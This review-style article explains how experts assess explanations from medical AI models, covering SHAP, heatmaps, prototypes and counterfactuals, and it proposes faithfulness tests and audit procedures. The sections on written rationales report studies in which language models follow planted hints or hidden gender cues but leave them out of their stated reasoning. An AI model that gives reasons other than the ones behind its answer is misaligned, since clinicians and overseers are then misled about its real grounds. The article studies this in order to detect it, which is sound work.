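# Human Expert Review of Model Explanations in High-Stakes Decisions

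## What experts are asked to review

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, each work through 65 fetal ultrasound images and estimate the age of the pregnancy in days. Beside the image, the clinician saw a machine-learning model's estimate and a few patches from older scans that the model had matched to parts of the new one. The patches were meant to help the clinician decide whether to keep their own estimate, take the model's, or choose a figure between the two.

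The patches are an explanation, which in this field means any output meant to show why a model gave a prediction. Models need explaining because nobody writes their rules. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and the finished numbers mean nothing to a doctor and little to the developer. Such models are usually called black boxes. An explanation is supposed to put some of what happens inside the model into terms an expert can judge. A dermatologist who knows nothing about neural networks can still object if a diagnosis of melanoma rests on the ruler lying beside the mole. Such a ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound connection with the disease. Safety engineers face a similar task when a manufacturer wants to put a learned component into an aircraft.

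### Two kinds of review

Experts review explanations at two points in a model's life. One is the pre-release audit, in which specialists use explanations to judge the model as a whole before anyone uses it on patients. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a thorough audit. Two dermatologists, working independently and blind, examined thousands of computer-altered skin images and recorded which visible attributes pushed each of five models towards predicting melanoma. Two of the models were smartphone apps already available to consumers before the audit, but the work is the same. Such findings can lead a developer to clean the training data, drop an input, retrain the model or abandon it. A hospital or regulator can respond by narrowing the permitted use or refusing it.

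The sonographer does a case review, in which one clinician uses an explanation to decide about one patient, usually in the middle of other work. Nicolson and colleagues' participants spent on average between 17 and 20 seconds on an image once they had the model's help. The sonographer can change the decision about that patient but very little else. If the model relies on a shortcut, it will do so again for the next patient unless she reports the fault and somebody acts on the report. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, count such reports among the benefits of explaining single predictions, since the people who use a model every day may run into failures that its developers never foresaw.

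### Attributions and the Shapley value

Much of the medical work uses attributions, which give each input a share of the prediction. For example, the Prescience model reads the standard sensors during general anaesthesia and computes the risk that the patient's blood oxygen will fall too low. According to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, the anaesthetist sees the risk and the factors behind it in real time, and so has some idea of what to correct.

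The shares are commonly Shapley values, which come from game theory and were originally a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the formula to machine learning under the name SHAP, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found SHAP to be the dominant explanation method in that specialty.

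A model might predict the risk of a complication from two signs, fever and low blood oxygen. It gives a risk of 10% to a patient with neither sign, 20% with fever only, 30% with low oxygen only and 60% with both. How much of the 60% is attributed to fever depends on which sign is added first, so the method calculates fever's contribution in both orders and averages the two results.

| Order of adding the signs | Fever adds | Low oxygen adds |
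|---|---|---|
| Fever, then low oxygen | 10 points (10 to 20) | 40 points (20 to 60) |
| Low oxygen, then fever | 30 points (30 to 60) | 20 points (10 to 30) |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

Fever receives 20 points and low oxygen 30, and with the starting 10 they add up to 60. For a model with M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half.

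Lundberg and Lee argue that this formula is the only additive scheme with three properties. The shares sum to the prediction (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input gets a share of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its share does not fall (consistency).

These are good properties, but a clinician can still misread the result. If she is told that fever contributed 20 points, she might think the same patient would have a 40% risk without fever, when the model's figure is 30%. Fever and low oxygen together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits that surplus equally between them, so the list of shares doesn't show that the danger comes from the combination.

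The shares also depend on the starting point. The example starts from a patient with neither sign, whereas SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and treats a missing feature as unknown. Suppose half of all patients have fever and half have low oxygen, independently of each other. The average prediction is then 30%, and the same calculation for the same patient gives fever 12.5 points and low oxygen 17.5. Both lists are correct, but they use different starting points, and the expert has to guess which one was used if the display doesn't show it.

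The number of predictions required also rises from four for two features to more than a million for twenty, so software estimates the values from samples. Many of these estimates assume that the features vary independently, but vital signs generally do not.

### Pictures, comparable cases and words

For images, the usual attribution is a heatmap drawn over the picture, with the most influential regions coloured most strongly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way of making one. An image network passes the picture through successive layers of filters, and each filter in the last of these layers produces a small grid recording where in the picture its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a chosen diagnosis would respond to a change in each grid and uses the average response as that grid's weight. It then adds the weighted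 grids together and sets negative values to zero, so regions that count against the diagnosis do not appear. In the original paper's networks, the grid measured 14 by 14, so each cell covered about half a per cent of the picture. The heatmap looks smooth on screen because the grid is stretched to fit the picture.

A coarse map can expose a gross fault. Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe how researchers used a related kind of map on chest X-rays and found that the letters marking the patient's left and right sides were driving the prediction. When the highlighted region is medically sensible, the map is much less informative, because it shows the region's location but not how the model used it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two heatmaps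 of one dog photograph that look essentially the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". DeGrave and colleagues add that heatmaps are poorly suited to dermatology, since signs such as several colours of pigment overlap in one spot or spread across the whole lesion.

The ultrasound patches explain an estimate by pointing to similar cases. The model compares parts of the new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes, and bases its estimate on how closely they match. Nicolson and colleagues liken this to a clinician who estimates that a fetus is at 30 weeks because it resembles a 30-week fetus from an earlier scan. The format is familiar to doctors, who learn a good deal from remembered cases. However, a pair of patches shows only that the model scored them as alike, not which feature they share, which might be the shape of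 the skull or the brightness setting of the machine.

A counterfactual is a version of the input altered so that the model gives a different answer. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to produce them for skin lesions. In one example, the model classed a lesion as malignant, and the altered version, which it classed as benign, had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. The auditors could infer that darker pigment and spots on the surrounding skin both raised the model's estimate of malignancy. This inference holds only if every visible change matters to the model. The published technique that DeGrave and colleagues started from sometimes altered irrelevant details too, so they modified the training to discourage that. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies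 the same idea to microscope slides of tumours, on the grounds that heatmaps show which regions influence the model but little about which features in them matter, and leave room for confirmation bias.

Written rationales justify a prediction in ordinary language, and they usually come from a language model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a management plan and worked with an AI system that made recommendations. For such a patient, a rationale might read: "The pain came on with exertion and the patient has risk factors for coronary disease, so a cardiac cause should be excluded first." Rationales are the easiest type of explanation to read and argue with. However, even when the clinical reasoning in a rationale is sensible, the system may not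 have reached its recommendation that way.

All these devices accompany a model that people cannot read or, with prototypes, can read only in part. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Doctors have used such models for decades as scoring systems, which assign a few points to each of a few findings and use the total to indicate risk. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that these are small enough to memorise. Algorithms can now learn them from data. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score. Larger readable models use one curve for each feature and add the curves together. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe one for pneumonia in which doctors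 could see at once that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

An explanation can lack faithfulness or plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful, so an expert's approval is evidence only of plausibility. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) treats faithfulness as the field's central difficulty because people can't directly access the model's logic to check an explanation against it.

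Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and a model learns to predict pneumonia from traces that the machine leaves at the edge of the image. For a patient with pneumonia who was X-rayed in bed, the model gives a high probability, and a language model gives a shadow in the lower right lung as the reason. The shadow is there, and the radiologist agrees with both the prediction and the reason. Both are medically correct, but the shadow did not affect the prediction. Erasing it would leave the probability unchanged, while cropping the edge of the image would make the probability drop sharply. The model will also give a high probability for the next patient with clear lungs who is X-rayed in bed.

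Cinà and colleagues make the same point with a real format, the heatmap. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, the clinician assumes that the model's output depends on the area being a kidney, but it may depend on some other property of those pixels. The recent review *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* warns that heatmaps can look convincing without being faithful to the model, and recommends checking them against lesion outlines drawn by experts. That check is worth making, but a close match would again show only that the heatmap is plausible.

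An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, which is what an auditor hopes to find if the model has a fault. The explanation that pointed to letters on the chest X-rays described the model accurately, even though the letters were an absurd basis for a diagnosis. Other explanations are neither faithful nor plausible. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used such explanations to test whether doctors accept them blindly. The study shuffled the pairing of features and contributions in ten cases and had experts confirm that the results did not match even rare clinical situations. It then showed the results to physicians without a warning.

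Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, the behaviour of moving a decision towards the model's output. If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees a model estimate of 220 and settles on 210, her reliance is 0.5 because she has moved half the distance. A person's reliance can differ from their stated trust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a seminar by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, reports that medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but that the advice swayed their decisions just as much. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

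Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is more accurate than the person and not following it when it is less accurate. If the true age in the example is 218 days, the model is 2 days out and the sonographer is 18 days out, so she is right to move towards the model's estimate. Staying at 200 would be under-reliance. If the true age is 203 days, she was closer than the model, and moving towards its estimate is over-reliance. The definition ignores the accuracy of the final estimate, which occasionally leads to odd classifications. If the true age is 209 days, the model is 11 days out and she is 9 days out, so moving halfway towards the model's estimate would count as over-reliance, although it brings her to within a day of the true age.

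### The dispute over high-stakes use

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build models they can read. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may misdescribe how the model works, because two formulas can give the same answers using different inputs. She gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a simplified copy could reproduce the model's predictions using race and wrongly suggest that the model used it too.

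Errors in explanations are a bigger problem for case review than for audit. An auditor who reads thousands of explanations can tolerate scattered errors as long as they don't all lean the same way, but a clinician with one patient can't rely on errors averaging out.

Rudin's proposal would have a serious drawback if readable models were much less accurate, but Rudin denies that they generally are. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes does equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and correcting them. This evidence is strong for tables of meaningful variables, such as age, blood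 pressure or previous strokes, but weaker for scans and photographs. Rudin and colleagues say that networks built around prototypes lose no accuracy on such images, but these networks are only partially interpretable under the distinction the researchers draw between full and partial interpretability.

Others doubt that simple models provide the expected benefits. *No silver bullet* argues that even a decision tree can mislead a reader who inspects it by hand, because the path to a prediction may include any number of conditions that made no difference, and a program must compute which ones mattered. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends readable models in medicine, acknowledges a hard case in which a five-variable model detects 75% of impending cardiac arrests and an opaque one detects 85%. The figures are invented, but the choice is serious because the opaque model would catch ten more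 arrests in every hundred. The paper replies in part that such gaps often reflect too little work on the readable model, but this helps only where more work would close the gap.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share much of the same distrust of explanations but propose a different remedy. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* argues that existing methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about a single patient. It recommends rigorous internal and external validation, which in practice means testing a model on patients it was not trained on, including patients from other hospitals. It also cautions against making explainability a condition of clinical use. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that the growing consensus for requiring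 explanations overstates the benefits and understates the drawbacks. Supporters of this view often point out that doctors prescribe drugs on the strength of trials even when nobody knows how the drugs work.

Another argument is behavioural, and it is a problem for Rudin's side too. In her seminar, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. Rudin and colleagues say legibility permits "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", but the experiment suggests that seeing the formula may make people worse at that decision.

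Cinà and colleagues defend explanation as a form of oversight. They agree that validation is necessary and that explanation cannot replace it. But they argue that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, go out of date, and don't cover every situation that arises when a model is in use. They reject the comparison with drugs and compare models instead to radiography machines, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because somebody has to control the machines' failure modes. They also think the objection to explaining single predictions applies mainly to images. A pixel has no meaning by itself, but a clinician who learns that a prediction was based on body-mass index and glucose can consider whether that makes sense for the patient.

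The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ghassemi wants aggressive audits of models for bias and regards explanations as a proper tool for them, so the two sides largely agree on pre-release audits. Rudin and colleagues think readability is probably unnecessary where a person can verify the output directly, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart. The two sides still disagree about case review when a clinician cannot check the prediction herself in time. That disagreement depends on whether the explanation is faithful and whether a clinician who sees a bad reason will overrule the model.

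## Checking an explanation before showing it to an expert

The radiologist in the portable X-ray example could not tell from the rationale that the model's answer came from traces at the edge of the image. Only an experiment on the model, such as cropping the edge, could reveal that. A clinician rarely has the access or the time to run one during a case. The developer has both, and so has to test explanations for faithfulness before any expert reviews them. Otherwise the expert may approve a faulty model because its explanations look sensible, or reject a sound one because a bad method produced its heatmaps.

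Usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so each test looks for one particular way of going wrong.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the most basic test. A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold everything it has learned. If a tester replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that describes the network should change. The researchers randomised the weights in stages, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input, and compared the heatmap after each stage with the original.

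Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. It works back through the network as a gradient does but discards negative values, which produces a crisp picture of the object's outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's map by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. An edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model, gives strikingly similar pictures.

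Integrated gradients and a simpler related method, which both multiply a gradient by the image's values, gave mixed results. Randomising the model's weights scrambled the signs of their attributions, so evidence for a label could become evidence against it, but the outline of the photographed bird remained visible. The explanation would therefore have looked sensible to a reviewer both before and after the randomisation.

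In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled examples, and compared the resulting heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

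Passing the randomisation test shows only that the heatmap depends on the model. A method that always highlighted the least important pixels would also pass, because those pixels would change with the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for a new kind of image model and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot support that conclusion.

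Failing the randomisation test can also be misleading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When the study used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop passed. One likely reason is that any method has little else to highlight when a picture contains a single object. Still, the test takes little compute and catches errors that other tests miss. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the methods that failed do well on other measures of quality, so a developer who skipped the randomisation test might well choose one of them.

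### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction falls further than it does after random removals. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the same features back. Both tests measure the model's behavior directly, but their results need careful interpretation when features interact.

The two-feature model from the first section gave a patient with fever and low blood oxygen a risk of 60%. Deleting low oxygen lowers the risk by 40 points, to 20%, although that feature's Shapley value is 30 points.

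| Sign | Rise when added to a patient with neither | Fall when removed from a patient with both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 10 points | 30 points | 20 points |
| Low oxygen | 20 points | 40 points | 30 points |

All these figures are correct, but they differ in how much they include of the 20-point surplus that appears only when both signs are present. Deleting low oxygen removes its own 20 points and the whole surplus, inserting it alone adds none of the surplus, and its Shapley value includes half. The two deletions add up to 70 points, more than the 50-point difference between this patient and one with neither sign, because each deletion removes the full surplus.

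Readers should therefore treat the 30-point bar as a share of a total. A clinician who wants to know what the model would predict if the patient's oxygen were normal needs the deletion result, which a good display would print beside the bar. Neither figure shows what giving the patient oxygen would do, since editing a model's input is not a treatment. It is more reasonable for a tester to compare the order of the effects than to require the drop to equal the Shapley value, because that requirement would fail a correct explanation. Deleting low oxygen does change the prediction more than deleting fever, as the Shapley values imply it should.

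Interaction can also hide a feature's influence completely. Suppose another model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither sign and 60% for a patient with either or both. For a patient with both, deleting one sign changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the predicted risk by 50 percentage points, and each sign has a Shapley value of 25 points. Someone who deleted features one at a time would conclude that the model used neither sign, so testers need to delete features in groups as well.

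With images, the tester also has to decide what to cover the pixels with. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called ReX, which divides an image into four blocks and covers every combination of them with a fixed value, typically zero. It keeps the combinations that leave the diagnosis unchanged, divides them further and repeats the process many times. This yields a small set of pixels that is sufficient, meaning that the model gives the same diagnosis when everything else is covered. A stricter version also requires the diagnosis to change when only those pixels are covered. However, a brain scan with a black rectangle in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the rectangle rather than to the missing tissue. Repeating the test with a different filling, such as a blur, helps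 to show which of these caused the change. Covering is also less informative when the model has found no tumour, because there is no suspicious region to cover.

Counterfactuals need a related check because some visible alterations may not affect the model's output. Kelly and colleagues warn that when a second network generates the image, its tendencies get mixed with the classifier's. Their alternative avoids the second network by copying in pixel values already found to be influential in a similar image. With any method, the tester can undo the alterations individually and in groups to see which reversals restore the original answer.

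### Planted shortcuts, small changes and rival methods

Unlike the other tests, planting a shortcut lets the developer check an explanation against a known answer. The developer adds a mark, such as a letter in the corner, to most of the training images that show the disease, and trains a copy of the model on the altered data. The developer then adds and removes the mark on new images to check that the copy relies on it. If it does, an explanation that doesn't point to the mark is wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* takes a similar approach with its two-object pictures, where the object that determines the label is known.

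A method that passes can reveal this kind of shortcut in this kind of model, but many real shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedicalPatchNet* that a scanner manufacturer's image processing affects contrast across the whole picture, so a heatmap that shows its influence looks much the same everywhere. A pass also does not mean that auditors who look at the heatmap will notice a shortcut they have not been told to expect. Testing that requires experiments on the auditors.

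A stability test generates the explanation again after a change to the input that should not matter, such as shifting an X-ray by a few pixels or rewording a question. The comparison is fair only when the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes, the model itself is unstable, and a faithful explanation should change too.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran such repetitions on six language models, some of them small or old, with 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark. After a rewording, the models kept their answers between 49% and 90% of the time. In a question about a newborn with a heart defect, one of three rewordings changed the answer although the clinical content was identical. They also asked each model every question ten times. The explanations from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 varied the most, yet the facts it cited influenced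 its answers more often than any other model's did. MiniMax's explanations were among the most uniform, but its cited facts had the least influence. Testing whether explanations are stable therefore can't replace testing whether they are faithful.

Developers can also run several explanation methods on the same case. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* does this for a brain-tumour model and reports visibly different heatmaps. In the glioma example, one method's map concentrated on the tumour, while most of the others were coarse and noisy. Keeping the map that best fits the tumour would select for plausibility.

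Two methods can disagree without either being wrong if they answer different questions, as the 40 points and the 30 points for low oxygen do. If they are meant to answer the same question but name different regions, at least one has failed. Agreement can also mislead, because methods with different names may perform the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, two well-known methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, are equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. Under those conditions, matching heatmaps from all three methods would amount to one piece of evidence.

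### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often compare a heatmap with the region a doctor would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for seven heatmap methods and ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group outlined it again to set a human standard. The researchers used two scores. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the reference outline, divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is how often the most highlighted point falls inside the reference outline.

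Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average about a quarter worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% worse, and Grad-CAM generally did poorly on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. It did better than the radiologists on some findings, such as consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung), where its overlap was 56.1% better. The comparison covered only cases where the model had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap. The model distinguished X-rays with support devices from those without almost perfectly, but the most highlighted point fell on a device only 35.7% of the time.

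Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented these results as a reason for caution about heatmaps. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises an earlier chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, which tested eight methods and reached a similar conclusion. But Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a badly placed heatmap results from a flaw in the method or in the model, because a faithful heatmap would also score badly if the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

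Wienholt and colleagues tested a model that makes its own heatmaps on the same collection of outlined X-rays. The model cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately and averages the scores, so its basic heatmap displays the scores behind the average. It diagnosed almost as well as a conventional network. Its most highlighted point fell inside the outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the conventional network and 81.4% for a radiologist. The new model's heatmaps overlapped the outlines better when the researchers also counted false alarms and missed findings, but a variant of Grad-CAM did better on correct detections alone, the only cases Saporta and colleagues used in their main comparison.

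Wienholt and colleagues do not regard these scores as proof of faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a fracture detector is trained on X-rays in which every fracture image carries the letter R and every other image the letter L, and the model uses only the letters. A heatmap method that correctly highlights the letter never scores a hit, while one that highlights bones at random sometimes hits a fracture and so scores higher. A legitimate difference in approach can also lower the score. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, for example, while a model may need only its edges.

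Once a method has passed the faithfulness tests, comparing its heatmaps with doctors' outlines is useful because a mismatch can reveal how the model reached its answer. Wienholt and colleagues' model wrongly classified one X-ray as showing a collapsed lung. Its heatmap highlighted a chest tube, as did three heatmap methods applied to the conventional network. Doctors use such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube had become a shortcut for identifying the condition.

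### Written rationales

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It argues that faithfulness needs its own score because an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it. Testers can adapt the methods used for images by deleting the facts that a rationale cites, planting a misleading hint, or editing the rationale itself.

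A precise definition comes from Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*. For each fact in a question, they change the fact, leave everything else alone and measure how far the model's distribution of answers moves. They also measure how often the model's rationales imply that the fact mattered. The faithfulness of the rationales for question x is the correlation between these quantities across all the facts:

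F(x) = corr(effect of each fact on the answer, rate at which rationales cite it)

A score near 1 means that the rationales most often cite the facts that most affected the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 was given a man and a woman as candidates for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest unchanged, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. The rationales cited age, skills and personality but never gender. Matton and colleagues also found rationales on medical questions that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer.

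*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, each supported by a quotation from the question. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In the similar test by Bolla and colleagues, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

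These figures do not show that the other reasons were invented. One question in Afolabi and colleagues' materials describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. A specialist could diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome even if the silver hair were left out, but it would still be one of her reasons when she read the full description. The model in which either sign was enough behaved the same way. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one detail at a time gives only a lower bound on influence.

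Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer for 21.2% of cited concepts when the model was right and 39.8% when it was wrong, and they suspect that many correct answers come from shortcuts. Redundancy may also explain this result, because easy questions tend to contain several clues that would each be enough. A model that is unsure of a hard question, meanwhile, may change its answer for almost any reason. Some of the changes could also be chance, since the least consistent model gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unaltered question. Afolabi and colleagues' claim that deletions helped more often than they harmed is also weak, because it compares rates within right and wrong answers, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

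In a hint experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's rationales mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers' keyword search could have missed subtle mentions, but the omissions are too common for that to matter much. A doctor reading most of these rationales would have been assessing a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

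Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They worked with non-medical questions and mostly small models. Using other tests, such as replacing the whole rationale with an ellipsis, they found that many rationales still affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales for the same question would mention it was close to 90% for one model. When the hint was in the question's metadata, generating more rationales made little difference. Whether a rationale is incomplete or unfaithful matters for understanding language models, but a clinician normally reads only one rationale. If it omits whatever decided the answer, she cannot assess the model's real grounds in either case.

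More disclosure does not necessarily make a model safer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a model about the colours of shapes and marked a wrong answer on the image. The model chose the wrong answer in 88% of 50 scenes, usually without mentioning the mark. When the researchers added a misleading sentence, wrong answers rose to 98%, but wrong answers with rationales that mentioned neither cue fell from 80% of scenes to 12%. Most rationales mentioned only the sentence. In a matched set of 40 scenes, asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated the remaining wrong answers that mentioned neither cue, but the model still chose the wrong answer in 39 scenes.

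*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of medical rationales. The researchers changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, in the reasoning that two radiology models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, had written before answering. They then made each model continue from the edited text as though the text were its own. The answer followed the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. A tester who used only the second format would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignored its reasoning.

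These results show that the answer often depends on the rationale, but not that the rationale describes what the model found in the image. In the portable X-ray example, traces at the edge could lead a model to write that there is a shadow in the lung, which could then lead it to answer "pneumonia". The rationale would pass the editing test without revealing the shortcut. Both models followed edits about left and right least often, which is worrying in radiology. The test makes sense only for rationales written before the answer, because one added afterwards cannot have influenced it.

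### When to withhold an explanation

The developer should run these checks on the same version of the model, and the same kind of patients, that the experts will review. The pass marks should be fixed in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to save an attractive display. A workable procedure would be:

1. Randomise the weights. If a method's heatmaps barely change, withhold them all, unless a task with a known answer shows that the images were to blame.
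2. Plant a shortcut like those that the audit is meant to find, and confirm that the model uses it. If the explanation misses it, do not use that method to look for such shortcuts.
3. In each case, delete the highest-ranked features together, then delete the same number at random. If the first deletion affects the prediction no more than the second, withhold the explanation.
4. Repeat the explanation after harmless changes to the input. If the prediction holds but the main reason changes, withhold the explanation from case review. Auditors can still examine such explanations in bulk, provided that the errors do not all lean the same way.
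5. If two methods disagree about the main reason, establish whether they measure different things. If so, label each one accordingly. If not, withhold both until further tests show which is wrong.
6. Do not present a written rationale as the model's grounds if planted hints change the answer without appearing in the text, or if editing the text leaves the answer unchanged. A reviewer may still find it useful as an argument to check against the patient's record, but the label should make clear that it is only that.

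All three commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested would have failed under the hint rule. An explanation that passes should go to the experts even if it looks strange. If the developer removes heatmaps that highlight a chest tube or a letter in the corner of the image, the auditors lose their best chance of finding the fault.

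## Examining a model with experts before it is used

Even a sound explanation is of limited use if experts only look through examples and comment on whatever seems odd. They may well notice a chest tube or a letter in the corner of an image, but their comments won't show how common the fault is, whether the model really uses the feature, or what they missed. A pre-release audit needs a procedure for finding these things out.

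### Running an audit

Auditors first state what they want to find out. For the pneumonia model that learned from portable X-rays, they could ask which visible features, other than signs of lung disease, change the predicted probability. They also record which model version and which patients the answer should cover.

Auditors then choose the cases. A random sample lets them estimate how common a fault is, but it contains few of the model's errors and few patients from small groups. They therefore add cases of both kinds and count these separately to avoid distorting the estimate.

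Each expert describes the cases alone and without seeing the model's output, because a radiologist who knows that the model has predicted pneumonia is likely to look for reasons to agree. Experts describe the images in their own words so that they can mention things the developers never considered, although someone must later decide whether phrases such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" mean the same thing.

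Comparing the descriptions shows which observations depend on who was looking. Raw agreement is misleading for rare features, because two people who seldom report a feature will agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each report hair in 10 of the same 100 images, but they both report it in only 5. They agree on 90 images, the 5 where both report hair and the 85 where neither does. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A high kappa doesn't prove the experts right, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

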